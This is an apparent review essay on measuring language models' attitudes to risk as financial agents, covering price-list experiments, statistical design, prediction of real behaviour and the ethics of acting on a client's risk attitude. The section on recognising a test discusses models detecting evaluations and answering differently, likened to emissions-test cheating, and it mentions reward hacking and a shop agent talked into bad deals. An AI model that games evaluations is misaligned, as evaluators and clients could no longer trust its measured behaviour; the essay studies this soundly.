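Holt and Laury's price list is more than twenty years old, and the training data of language models almost certainly includes many discussions of it. A model could therefore repeat an answer from them instead of making a choice. Mikaelson and colleagues think questions about money are especially likely to bring out human attitudes that the model has learned from such studies. This is one reason they used tokens with no established value.

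But models do not simply repeat what human subjects did. GPT-4o was far more cooperative than the people in the original study. The newest models are close to risk-neutral on small gambles, while people are usually risk-averse.

It is harder to rule out that a model is repeating the textbook solution. A textbook that explains the price list will also give the answer that a risk-neutral person makes four safe choices, and a model that has memorised this gives the same answer as one that has worked it out.

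A researcher could test whether a model is recalling or calculating its answers by changing the numbers and keeping the familiar layout. If she lowered the top prize of option B from $3.85 to $2.80, a risk-neutral chooser should make six safe choices before switching, but a model repeating the textbook answer would still switch after four. She could also present the original list as a choice between two crops and see whether the switching point moves.

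None of the experiments described so far compares a published item with a disguised one in this way. Lu and colleagues came closest. They found that GPT-4o nearly always cooperated with a defector under the instructions written for human subjects, but hardly ever under instructions rewritten for the model, even though the payoffs were the same. But the new instructions were meant to suit the model, so GPT-4o may have behaved differently because it understood them better rather than because it recognised the old ones.

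Familiarity with the material also does not always make a test invalid, because an agent has the same knowledge when it works for clients. If a model is careful with a hypothetical pension because it has read a great deal about prudent investing, it will probably be careful with a real one for the same reason. Familiarity is a problem when the knowledge is useful only in the test, as with Holt and Laury's ten rows of lottery choices, which no client will present to an agent.

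### Recognition of a test

A model may detect that it is being tested even if it has never seen the particular experiment. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models often detect evaluations. Mikaelson and colleagues cite this work as a reason to be especially wary of models' answers about what they would do in hypothetical situations.

AI agents can easily recognize many economic experiments as experiments. For example, the basic token question in Mikaelson and colleagues' study begins "YOU are playing a choice game", which is not how a client talks to a broker.

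Economists have a similar problem with human subjects, who sometimes guess what the experimenter hopes to see and behave accordingly. Wang, Yao and colleagues cite a game in which one person decides how much money to share with another. When the economist Pablo Brañas-Garza added the words "Note that he relies on you" to the instructions, people gave more. A model trained to produce answers that human raters like could be at least as sensitive to such hints, and its developer would have a commercial interest in seeing it pass the test.

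Mikaelson and colleagues provide some evidence about whether being watched matters. They added several sentences to the token question, including one telling the model that a financial adviser would review its answer. Three of the four leading models gave almost the same certainty equivalent with most of the added sentences. However, the published figures leave out the most divergent fifth, which could include the adviser sentence. A model that expects a review may also still believe that the money is real, so adding this sentence is a poor substitute for comparing a test with live work.

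The safeguards that Chen and colleagues propose against cheating also apply here. Evaluators would keep payoffs and wording secret, vary the institutional setting, and look for "fair play" that stays the same whatever the payoffs are. Such behaviour would suggest that the software had recognised the game and produced a well-behaved answer. Regulators would treat such software like the devices that cheat car emissions tests.

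Changing the payoffs is a good defence against memorised answers. It is less effective at stopping an agent from recognising the experiment, because a coin toss for $13.70 looks as much like an experiment as one for $20. Changing the setting should help more with this, if the evaluator can make the question look like ordinary work.

Unchanging fair play isn't a reliable sign of cheating either. The unmodified GPT-4o played this way in the prisoner's dilemmas, and Chen and colleagues attributed this to naivety. Looking for fair play would also miss cheating in lottery tasks, where software could recognise the task, calculate the expected value and give an answer that responds perfectly to the payoffs.

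The comparison with car makers fits when a company has deliberately installed a test detector. But a model could learn to spot tests from its training text without anyone intending it to. The emissions analogy doesn't settle whether a developer is at fault for behavior it didn't design, so a regulator would have to decide that.

### Fifty answers from one model

Mikaelson and colleagues asked a model to make each token choice 50 times. If they had asked 50 people instead, those people would have differed in age, wealth and temperament, and their average answer would have been some evidence about people in general. Fifty answers from one model show only how that model tends to answer that question.

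Giving the model different identities doesn't turn it into a population. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, had three models play sellers in an auction. In each of 60 rounds, the seller set a reserve price, the lowest price it would accept. Each model played 40 sellers, who had the age, gender and field of study of real participants in earlier experiments. The standard deviation of the prices, across all sellers and rounds, was as follows:

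| Sellers | Average reserve price | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 |

The results of three full runs of the experiment had correlations above 0.99, and changing the temperature setting made no difference. The models are old, but the newest ones vary even less on simple lotteries, so there is little reason to think the problem has gone away.

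A wide spread of answers wouldn't prove that a model represents many people. In the games that Wang, Yao and colleagues ran, a small Llama model's answers varied almost as much as those of human subjects, with a normalised spread of 0.22 for the model and 0.23 for the people. But some of the human spread comes from lasting differences between people, while all of the model's comes from repeated answers by one model with no persona.

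Opus 5 valued the token gamble at 9.10, with a 95% interval from 8.96 to 9.20. The interval shows how precisely 50 repetitions of each choice estimate the switching point for one question. It does not account for changes in wording. Swapping the order of the options moved Opus 5's switching point by 0.95, about four times the width of the interval.

Suppose a researcher wants to know a model's typical certainty equivalent over all reasonable wordings. She tries m wordings and runs through the price list n times with each. If certainty equivalents differ by a standard deviation of B between wordings and W between repetitions, the standard error of her average is

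√(B²/m + W²/(mn))

Suppose the standard deviation between wordings (B) and the standard deviation between repetitions of the same wording (W) are both 0.3 tokens. With one wording and 50 repetitions, the standard error is 0.30, and even a million repetitions would barely reduce it. With 50 wordings and one run each, it is 0.06. Both plans use 50 runs, but the second is five times as precise. A researcher who used the first plan and reported only the variation between repetitions would claim a standard error of 0.04.

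More repetitions also don't help if a model always switches between 9 and 10 tokens. Only smaller steps in the price list can locate its switching point more precisely.

For someone vetting an agent, it doesn't matter that all 50 answers come from one model, because that model is what she wants to know about. But it would be a mistake to generalise from those answers to other models. For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models, which is nine in Mikaelson and colleagues' main comparison. Even these nine are probably not independent, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

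### The format of the question

The way an experimenter collects the answers can also change them. In the budget-line task, Wang, Yao and colleagues had models divide 100 points between the two accounts at 25 different sets of prices. They compared three ways of asking. In the first, the model answered one round at a time and could see the conversation so far. In the second, it received all 25 rounds in a single prompt. In the third, it went round by round again but had to pick from 21 ready-made divisions. As before, a score of 1 means full consistency:

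| Model | One round at a time | All rounds in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |

Human averages in comparable studies range from 0.881 to 0.980. Qwen 2.5 would therefore seem unusually rational or irrational for a person, depending on whether the experimenter sent the questions separately or together.

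Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that a single prompt leaves less room for step-by-step reasoning. Alternatively, a model may look consistent in a continuing conversation because it can see its earlier answers and copy them. Asking each question in a new conversation, as Mikaelson and colleagues usually did, would show whether the model is still consistent when it can't see those answers.

The two larger models had no trouble with the budget lines, but the answer format affected their results in a second set of tasks on generosity, cooperation and risk. Across all four models, switching from free answers to multiple choice significantly changed the results of these tasks in 11 of 20 comparisons.

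Assigning the model a persona, such as "mathematician" or "investment fund manager", didn't change its consistency in any of 112 comparisons, but it changed the model's choices in the second set of tasks in 100 of 280. Occupations mattered more often than age, gender, education or ethnicity. A company that tells its agent to act as a fund manager may therefore get an agent that has different preferences but is just as consistent as before.

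The early GPT models were closer to risk-neutral when they wrote out their reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster's estimates may therefore not hold for an agent that reasons before it invests, because they rest on a model's internal scores for its answer. Nobody outside the developer can compare several leading models with and without reasoning, because users can't switch it off.

Tools could change an agent's choices without changing its attitudes. For example, an agent with a calculator is less likely to pick the wrong option because of an arithmetic mistake.

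Wang, Yao and colleagues recommend free-form answers, default settings and no persona. This is sensible for comparing a model with people, who come to a laboratory without a system prompt, but wrong for vetting an agent. If a broker's agent is told to be a "prudent adviser", reads a page of account data and has to return its orders in a fixed format, the test should include all of this. For this reason, Chen and colleagues would certify a model only together with its prompt and tools.

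Customers who connect their own agents to a brokerage account can each write different instructions, and no evaluator can test them all. It would be more practical to test a model under a range of typical instructions and report how much its choices vary. A model whose choices vary little is easier to certify but may also be harder for a customer to adjust.

### What a measured preference is

Suppose an agent passes every check so far and values a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens at 7.5 tokens. At least two explanations remain. The agent may treat each additional token as less useful than the last, as in the usual formula with a coefficient of 0.29. Or it may value all tokens equally but dislike uncertainty, and so give the better outcome a weight of 37.5% instead of 50%.

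Adding ten tokens to both outcomes, so that the gamble pays 30 or 10, would distinguish them. An agent of the first kind should value the new gamble at about 19.2 tokens, because the curve bends less at higher amounts. An agent of the second kind should value it at 10 + 0.375 × 20 = 17.5 tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to separate the two. A client would want to know whether the agent has understood her finances if the first explanation is correct, and whether it shares her dislike of uncertainty if the second is.

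A choice can also match a preference by accident. Wang, Yao and colleagues' tasks included the bomb risk game, in which a player decides how many of 100 boxes to open. Each box earns money, but one contains a bomb that destroys all the earnings. If each box earns $1, opening k boxes earns k × (100 − k)/100 dollars on average, which is highest at k = 50. DeepSeek V3 opened 50 boxes every time, so it looks perfectly risk-neutral.

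However, it also gave exactly half of its money every time in a game where players contribute to a common fund, so it may simply choose the middle of the range. Using two bombs could test this, because a risk-neutral player should then open only 33 boxes, while a player who always picks the middle would still open 50.

The tendency to follow expected value raises a similar doubt about the newest models. In the scenario about how many decisions an AI system may make without human review, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each compared a guaranteed 34 in 100 with a gamble averaging 45, and chose the gamble because 45 is larger. The replies that Mikaelson and colleagues print don't discuss whether more independence would be good. Both models were probably maximising the number in the question, whatever it counted, since it seems unlikely that both happened to prefer more independence.

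Some of the cautious choices also depended on how the model understood its task. In a few scenarios, such as one on agricultural policy, most of the change in choices after rewording came from an added sentence telling the model that its goal was to maximise the quantity in question. If the model had a settled dislike of risk, this sentence should have less effect, since the goal of maximising a harvest doesn't specify how much risk to accept.

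Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish attitudes that belong to the model itself from attitudes it adopts because it expects its user to have them. They note that tests with money are poorly suited to finding the first kind, because models may not care about money. For a person choosing an agent, the difference matters little as long as the agent keeps the same attitude when it works for her.

An economist can reply that, in the theory of revealed preference, a preference is only a compact description of choices, whatever goes on inside the chooser. Chen and colleagues ask only which action a system takes under given incentives, and whether it does the same when the description changes but the payoffs don't. On this view, a calculation rule is as good a basis for a preference as a feeling, and it may be better for vetting because it is easier to predict.

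This reply seems right, but the evaluator still has to find out which rule the agent follows, because two rules can give the same answers to every question in a test and very different answers outside it. Suppose an agent is offered a bet with an even chance of tripling a client's savings or losing them all. An agent that maximises expected value would take the bet, and take it again after every win. After ten rounds, the average result is almost 58 times the original sum, but the client has lost everything in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. An agent with a logarithmic utility function would refuse the first round.

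The leading models became more cautious as the sums grew, so they probably don't follow expected value to the point of ruin. But Mikaelson and colleagues used only single gambles with even odds, and they say later studies still need to test small chances of extreme losses.

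## Do experimental choices predict what an agent does with money?

People's choices in experiments mostly don't predict what they do with money. Laboratory measures of risk attitude predict choices in similar laboratory tasks, but predict little about how the same people save, insure themselves or invest. The evidence on language models is more limited but similar. A model's measured preferences predict its choices well in tasks that resemble the measurement, but much less reliably in other tasks.

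### Lottery choices and household finances

Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk*, tested 1,122 members of a panel that represents the Dutch population. Each person went through one of five measures of risk attitude. One was a plain question about willingness to take risks, and the other four were paid choices between gambles. Converted to the coefficient of relative risk aversion used earlier, where higher means more cautious, the paid measures gave these averages:

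| Measure | People | Average coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Two long price lists | 215 | 0.31 |
| Amount invested in one gamble | 213 | 0.44 |
| Holt and Laury's price list | 203 | 0.57 |
| Choice of one gamble from six | 241 | 2.25 |

The four groups came from the same panel, so their averages should be about equal. The differences would matter a great deal to an investor. A standard formula for the share of savings to put in a risky fund is

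share = (expected return above the safe rate) / (coefficient × volatility²)

For a fund that beats the safe rate by 4% a year with a volatility of 20%, a risk-aversion coefficient of 2.25 implies putting 44% of one's wealth in the fund. A coefficient of 0.44 implies 227%, which means borrowing more than the investor owns. The higher coefficient is partly puzzling, because 43% of that group took the option with no risk, compared with 4.3% in the study that introduced the task.

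Everyone then made three financial decisions in the experiment, about a portfolio, a mortgage and an insurance policy. Almost all the measures predicted the portfolio and mortgage choices, but only Holt and Laury's list predicted the insurance choice. Charness and colleagues also asked about six real behaviours: savings, risky investments, investment property, financial insurance, the deductible on health insurance and self-employment. They found no relation between the measures of risk attitude and how much risk people took in these behaviours.

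This null result is only weak evidence against the measures. Only 529 people reported their risky investments, so each measure could be tested on perhaps 100 to 120 people. A sample of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.2 almost half the time, where 1 means two measures move together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The real behaviours were also weakly related to one another, with no correlation above 0.17. Someone who holds shares may still choose a low deductible, so no single score can predict both well.

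Measures of risk-taking agree poorly even when the same person completes them. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, assessed 1,507 adults with 39 such measures. These were of three kinds: self-reports, counts of risky activities such as smoking or gambling, and tasks such as lottery choices. A later paper, *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, reports average correlations of 0.08 to 0.20 between measures of the same kind and 0.03 to 0.13 between measures of different kinds. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, question whether any single behavioural task is a valid measure.

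The self-reports did better, even though economists distrust what people say about themselves. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor of risk preference from them, which also explained part of the variation in how often people did risky things. The factor's test-retest correlation over six months was 0.85, according to *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components*, a brain study that drew on the same data. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures, found that behavioural tasks, which include lottery tasks, are considerably less stable over time than self-reports.

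Poor repeatability limits how well any test can predict:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the behaviour)

Reliability here is the correlation of a measure with itself when repeated. If the true correlation between test and behaviour is 0.5, and their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.30. With a language model, enough repetitions of the test can bring its reliability close to 1, which would raise the observed correlation to about 0.42. But repetition doesn't raise the true correlation, which the studies of models suggest is often low.

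### A model's principles and its choices

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether employees should be paid according to their contribution, and put each to the model in ten wordings. They then described concrete situations in which each option matched one of the competing principles. Their measure of deviation is

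D = |share of choices that follow the principle in context − share of general answers that endorse it|

An agent that endorses caution in nine of ten wordings but takes the cautious option in four of ten situations has a deviation of 0.5.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 questions | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Six questions about risk | 0.47 | 0.26 |

GPT-4.1 seems especially inconsistent about risk, but its average includes a complete reversal (a deviation of 1.0) on one of the six questions. Without that question, its average is 0.36, so six questions are too few to rank the two models.

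I would not read these numbers as contradictions in any case, and a saver shouldn't either.

The situations often change the substance of the question. For example, GPT-4.1 approved of sacrificing one life to save five but would not steer a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but someone could hold both views without contradiction. Similarly, a cautious investor may accept a gamble when the odds are good enough.

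The format of the questions also causes problems. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) criticise forced choices between two options because the answers reflect other influences as well as the model's genuine preferences. Gu and colleagues had a related problem and had to drop Claude 3.7 Sonnet from their comparison because it stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions.

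### From preferences to advice and work

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, ran a cleaner test at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They paired each of 72 donation recipients with every other and asked five unnamed leading models which of the two they preferred. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on donations or did other work, without being told to act on their preferences.

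| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two recipients to give to | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusals to give donation advice | More refusals for disliked recipients (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Accuracy on reading questions that earn a donation | Higher for liked recipients in two models, lower in one, no clear relation in two |
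| Success at longer tasks with tools | No significant relation in any model |

The advice question is nearly the same as the original one, which helps explain the high correlations. Still, the models divided the user's $100,000 largely according to their own preferences. If a model also favours some fund providers, a client could get skewed advice without knowing it. Slama and colleagues tested only one type of recipient, so their results are a reason to run the test with funds but don't yet show whether models favour some providers.

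The effect on the quality of the work was tiny. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. The longer tasks could not have revealed an effect that small. Each model attempted 53 general assistant tasks and 16 computer security tasks, five times for each of ten recipients. With a success rate near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between liked and disliked recipients would be roughly 4 percentage points for the general assistant tasks and 7 for the security tasks.

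Other researchers disagree about whether preferences affect effort. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings of outcomes to the choices of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. The same outcomes nevertheless failed to work as incentives. But *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persisted at an agentic task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. Persistence may be a more sensitive measure than success, since an agent can give up early on a task it would have failed anyway.

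### From questionnaires to games

A financial agent often has to weigh its client's gain against other people's, for example when it negotiates a price. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested whether standard preference tasks predict choices of this kind. They gave three open-weight models, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, a set of 15 such tasks and three games with a scripted partner. In each game, the model received 10 tokens a round for up to five rounds:

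- In the public-goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits both.
- In the collective-risk game, both may lose part of their money if they contribute too little between them.
- In the common-pool game, both draw on a shared resource that can run out.

Each choice could also help or harm the environment, by an amount that the instructions stated. Abels and colleagues fitted the same formula to the tasks and to the games. Leaving out a constant that only sets the scale, it is

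utility = m × [(1 − a) × own money + a × partner's money] − q × (gap between the two) + e × environmental outcome

Here m is the weight on money, a is the partner's share of that weight, q is dislike of inequality and e is concern for the environment. The researchers also estimated how often a model chose at random, repeated its last move or failed to plan ahead, to avoid counting mistakes as preferences.

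When the models had no instructions about what to value, the estimate of *a* was about one half from the preference tasks and close to zero from the games. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to the player and 0.8 to the partner, leaving aside inequality and the environment. If *a* is one half, contributing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and keeping the token is worth 0.5, so the model should contribute. If *a* is zero, contributing is worth 0.4 and keeping the token is worth 1, so the model should contribute nothing.

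The actual choices were closer to the second case. In all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than the preference tasks predicted. The comparison used only the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't explain the gap.

Results carried over better from one game to another. The researchers gave the models 23 sets of instructions about what to value, such as only their own money. They fitted the formula to one game and used it, unchanged, to predict choices in another. In most comparisons, it was at least as accurate as a benchmark that used the instructions and assumed perfect play. Fitting the formula to the collective-risk game gave the best predictions of choices in the other two games.

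Even so, the results don't quite show that games are better tests than questionnaires. The accuracy figures for transfer between games come from models with instructions, while the failed predictions from the preference tasks come from models without them. Varied instructions make any transfer look better, because a model told to be selfish will tend to be selfish everywhere. The fairest comparison uses the fitted weights. Weights from the preference tasks matched those from the games less closely than weights from other games did, mainly for money and the environment.

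The formula also has no term for attitude to risk. A cautious player would contribute more in the collective-risk game to avoid the loss, and the extra contribution would be attributed to something else when the formula was fitted. This may be partly why all three models appeared to put more weight on the environment in that game than in the common-pool game. The agreement that Sun and colleagues found between investing, medical and drone tasks is more relevant to risk, but those tasks were all simulated and similar in design.

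### Agents with real money

In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished first with a gain of about 22%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 finished last after losing more than 60%.

Luck alone could produce results like these. Suppose an agent with no skill borrows enough to hold a position worth five times its money, in a coin with an annual volatility of 50%. Over 17 days, the standard deviation of its return is about 5 × 50% × √(17/365), or 54%. A gain of 22% is less than half a standard deviation and a loss of 60% is slightly more than one, so neither would be unusual. The orders are more useful than the final ranking, because they show how much each model borrowed, how often it traded and what it did after a loss.

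Anthropic's Project Vend tested a wider range of behavior. In spring 2025, the company and its partner Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, and it lost money.

The agent's mistakes had little to do with its attitude to risk. It didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15. It priced metal cubes below cost because it hadn't checked what they cost, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Staff also talked it into handing out discount codes. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools mostly stopped the losses, but people could still talk the agent into bad deals.

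A lottery task would have revealed none of this, and it ends before an early mistake can affect a later decision. But Project Vend was one shop whose customers enjoyed testing the agent, so it can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. The models in both trials are also at least a year old.

### A study that could validate the tests

Mikaelson and colleagues say future research will examine whether their risk profiles predict misconduct such as reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. A saver's more ordinary concern is how much of her money the agent will put at risk. A study to test whether the profiles predict this could run as follows.

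The researchers would take about 40 agents, each a different model version with the same tools and the same instruction to invest a client's savings. They would measure each agent's risk attitude with gambles over the client's whole savings, since choices about a few tokens are a poor guide to large sums. They would then use the formula for the risky share to predict each agent's allocation, and publish the prediction before the agent traded. A coefficient of 2 implies 50% in the risky fund described earlier, and a coefficient of 4 implies 25%.

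Next, each agent would manage a simulated account of $100,000 for a year, in 50 market histories that are the same for all agents. The simulation should include fees, news, an order that fails and a client who writes in alarm when prices fall. Two further tasks, such as buying insurance and ordering inventory for a small shop with limited cash, would show whether the prediction holds outside investing. None of these tasks should appear in the risk test or in anything the developers can train on.

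The main outcome should be the average share of money at risk rather than the return, which depends too much on luck. The researchers should record errors and broken limits separately, because buying the wrong fund by mistake doesn't show that an agent prefers risk. They could then run a smaller trial with real money to check whether the agents behave the same way outside a simulation.

How high the correlation needs to be depends on the use. The table assumes that the agents' risky shares follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points:

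| Correlation between test and behaviour | Chance of ranking two agents correctly | Typical error in the predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 points |
| 0.3 | 60% | 19 points |
| 0.7 | 75% | 14 points |
| 0.9 | 86% | 9 points |

A correlation of 0.3 would be respectable in research on people, but it is nearly useless to a customer choosing between two agents. About 0.7 seems a reasonable minimum. The estimate is also less precise when fewer agents are tested. An observed correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval from about 0.50 to 0.83 with 40 agents, but from 0.07 to 0.93 with nine, the size of Mikaelson and colleagues' main panel.

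Anyone certifying that an agent will keep risk within a stated range should set a limit on the prediction error, for example that the actual share falls within 10 points of the prediction in nine runs out of ten. A high correlation is not enough, because even at 0.9, about a quarter of the predictions would be wrong by more than 10 points.

The lottery test should also predict an agent's behavior better than simpler methods do. One is to ask the agent how much risk it would take, since self-reports predicted people's behavior better than lottery choices did. Another is to watch the agent manage a simulated account for a month. If that trial predicts the rest of the year better than the lottery choices do, an evaluator who wants only a forecast should use the trial.

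## Can an agent act on its user's attitude to risk?

An AI agent can act on its user's attitude to risk only as far as it can find out what that attitude is. In the most direct test so far, an agent that had seen 13 of a person's choices between lotteries predicted 74% of that person's next choices, compared with 65% for an agent that knew nothing about the person. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who takes risks on another person's behalf should copy that person's attitude to risk.

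### Whose attitude should count

Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, describes a patient with two possible treatments. One costs her two years of life for certain. The other has a 10% chance of costing her 18 years and otherwise costs her nothing. The second treatment is slightly better on average, with 1.8 years lost, but a reasonable person could choose either. A relative who has to decide for her therefore can't settle the matter from the odds and the value of a year of life. Thoma sets out the main positions:

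- Deferential: the relative should use the patient's own attitude to risk, or her best guess at it.
- Required: everyone who chooses for others must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality or strong caution.
- Permissive: the relative may use any reasonable attitude, including her own.

Whether an agent should defer to its user's attitude to risk depends on what such an attitude is. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2024) imagine a cautious client whose adviser bets her retirement savings and wins, leaving her with slightly more than safe investments would have earned. If she was cautious only as a way of getting money, she has lost nothing, but if she also minds having her savings put at risk, the adviser has still wronged her.

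Thoma adds that overriding someone's attitude to risk may be harmless if it is only a method for making choices. For example, someone who always takes the left of two identical lettuces has no complaint if a friend buys the one on the right. But an attitude to risk may be part of a person's character, or a considered decision about how to pursue her goals, and then respect for her autonomy would be a reason to follow it. Thoma leaves the question open. Even on the permissive view, the adviser must act on a reasonable attitude to risk, and an attitude that allows betting someone's entire retirement savings is hard to defend as reasonable.

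Clatterbuck and colleagues think that whether an AI agent should match its user's attitude to risk depends on the agent's role. An agent that writes emails and arranges meetings in its user's name represents her, so it should take the risks she would take. Other agents are more like tools, and users can choose among several with known settings, as people already choose among retirement funds. In an example the paper reprints from the broker Charles Schwab, a conservative model portfolio would have returned 8.1% a year between 1970 and 2014, with a largest loss of 14%, and an aggressive one would have returned 10.0%, with a largest loss of 44%. A customer can choose between these without anyone measuring her attitude to risk.

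A developer can also combine the two approaches. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven designs, from the least control by the developer to the most:

1. The agent copies the user's attitude completely.
2. It copies the user's attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable.
3. It starts from a default and adjusts partly to the user.
4. It uses the typical attitude of people like the user.
5. The user picks from several agents with fixed attitudes.
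6. The developer sets the attitude, which varies with the stakes or the subject.
7. The developer sets one attitude for everything.

An agent that trades shares seems closer to a tool than to a representative, because the other party to a trade doesn't care whose character the order reflects. That would favour the fifth design. But a customer who connects a general-purpose model to her brokerage account probably gets something like the sixth, because leading models' attitudes to risk vary with the stakes and the subject. She may not know that anyone has made the choice of design for her.

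### A default for an unknown client

An agent told to "invest this sensibly" needs a default attitude to risk, because the instruction doesn't state one. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that someone choosing for another person should defer to that person's attitude if they know it, and otherwise use the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. She argues that a reasonable person could blame the chooser for being too bold, but not for being too careful. Thoma discusses Buchak's rule at length.

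Thoma objects that Buchak's original argument doesn't explain this asymmetry. Buchak later compared making a risky choice for someone to dividing goods among that person's possible future selves, where the worst-off self has the strongest claim. Thoma replies that this comparison would also justify choosing cautiously for someone known to be bold. Buchak (2026) has since used it to derive a single framework for known and unknown attitudes to risk.

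The formula for the risky share of a portfolio offers a simpler reason for the asymmetry. Take the fund that beats the safe rate by 4% a year with a volatility of 20%. A client with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 should put half her money in it, and a client with a coefficient of 10 should put in a tenth. If the agent chooses a different share, the yearly cost to the client is

½ × coefficient × volatility² × (actual share − ideal share)²

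This cost is the sure return that would make up for the error. If the agent doesn't know which client it has, its options are as follows:

| Share in the risky fund | Yearly cost if her coefficient is 2 | Yearly cost if her coefficient is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3.2 points |
| 22% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 10% | 0.6 points | 0 |

The same error costs the cautious client five times as much as the bold one, so the agent has good reason to lean towards caution. But 22% is a safer default than the more cautious 10%, because neither client loses more than about 0.3 points a year at 22%, while the bolder client loses twice that at 10%. If the agent knew that most of its clients were bold, it should go above 22%.

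Caution can also be the wrong default when every safe option is bad. In *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, Hecht (2021) argues that one may sometimes choose a riskier option for another person even though it is worse on average, especially if that person is vulnerable. Suppose the saver with $10,000 needs $20,000 in ten years to avoid losing her home. The sure 5.5% would give her about $17,100. A gamble with even odds of earning 7.5% or 2% a year would give her either $20,600 or $12,200. The average is only $16,400, but she would have an even chance of keeping the home. An agent that knew about the home would probably choose the gamble, which a cautious default would rule out.

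The case for using expected value as the default rests on long-run results. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that someone who always chooses the safe investment will very probably end up with much less than someone who accepts some risk. This argument works for many modest, largely independent bets, because gains and losses tend to even out, but it is weak for a choice that a client makes once with most of her money.

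People who choose for others don't provide a standard that an agent could copy either. Thoma cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu, which found that what people chose for others was "relatively unrelated" to what they predicted those others would choose. People were more cautious for others than for themselves in some settings and bolder in different ones. Thoma notes that this fits the permissive view best, since on either of the other views people would regularly be failing in their duty. But people do regularly fail in their duties, so the finding can't settle what an agent ought to do.

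### What models do with someone else's tokens

When the models in the 20-token game chose for a human or for another AI system, Mikaelson and colleagues told them to estimate what the recipient would prefer. The table gives the certainty equivalents, where 9.5 is risk-neutral and lower is more cautious:

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
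| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

The first five models were reliably more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves, and the other four were not. Llama 4 Maverick's change differed from the rest because it went from slightly risk-seeking to risk-neutral. Opus 5 took more risk with another AI system's tokens than with its own, while Kimi K3 and Llama 4 Maverick took less.

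Even the most cautious answers may underestimate how cautious people are. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote Holt and Laury's summary of their own experiments, which gives a typical risk-aversion coefficient of about 0.3 to 0.5. If people treated tokens like money, this range would imply a certainty equivalent between 5.0 and 7.4 tokens, below all nine values in the middle column. The comparison is rough because a token in this game buys nothing, so the models' answers could reasonably reflect people caring less about tokens than about cash.

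Mikaelson and colleagues take several new models' indifference to the recipient as a sign of strong commitment to expected value. That conclusion may be too broad for GPT-5.6, which was cautious when the money belonged to a teachers' pension fund. The question they relied on said that the recipient was human but described no needs. GPT-5.6 may respond to a client's circumstances but not to the mere fact that the client is a person.

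Because the models had to estimate the recipient's preferences, the test also combines a forecast with a decision. The two differed in Polman and Wu's analysis of people, so it would be worth asking a model for each separately. If it predicts that a user would settle for 7 tokens but then holds out for 9.5 on her behalf, a mistaken forecast of her attitude does not explain its decision.

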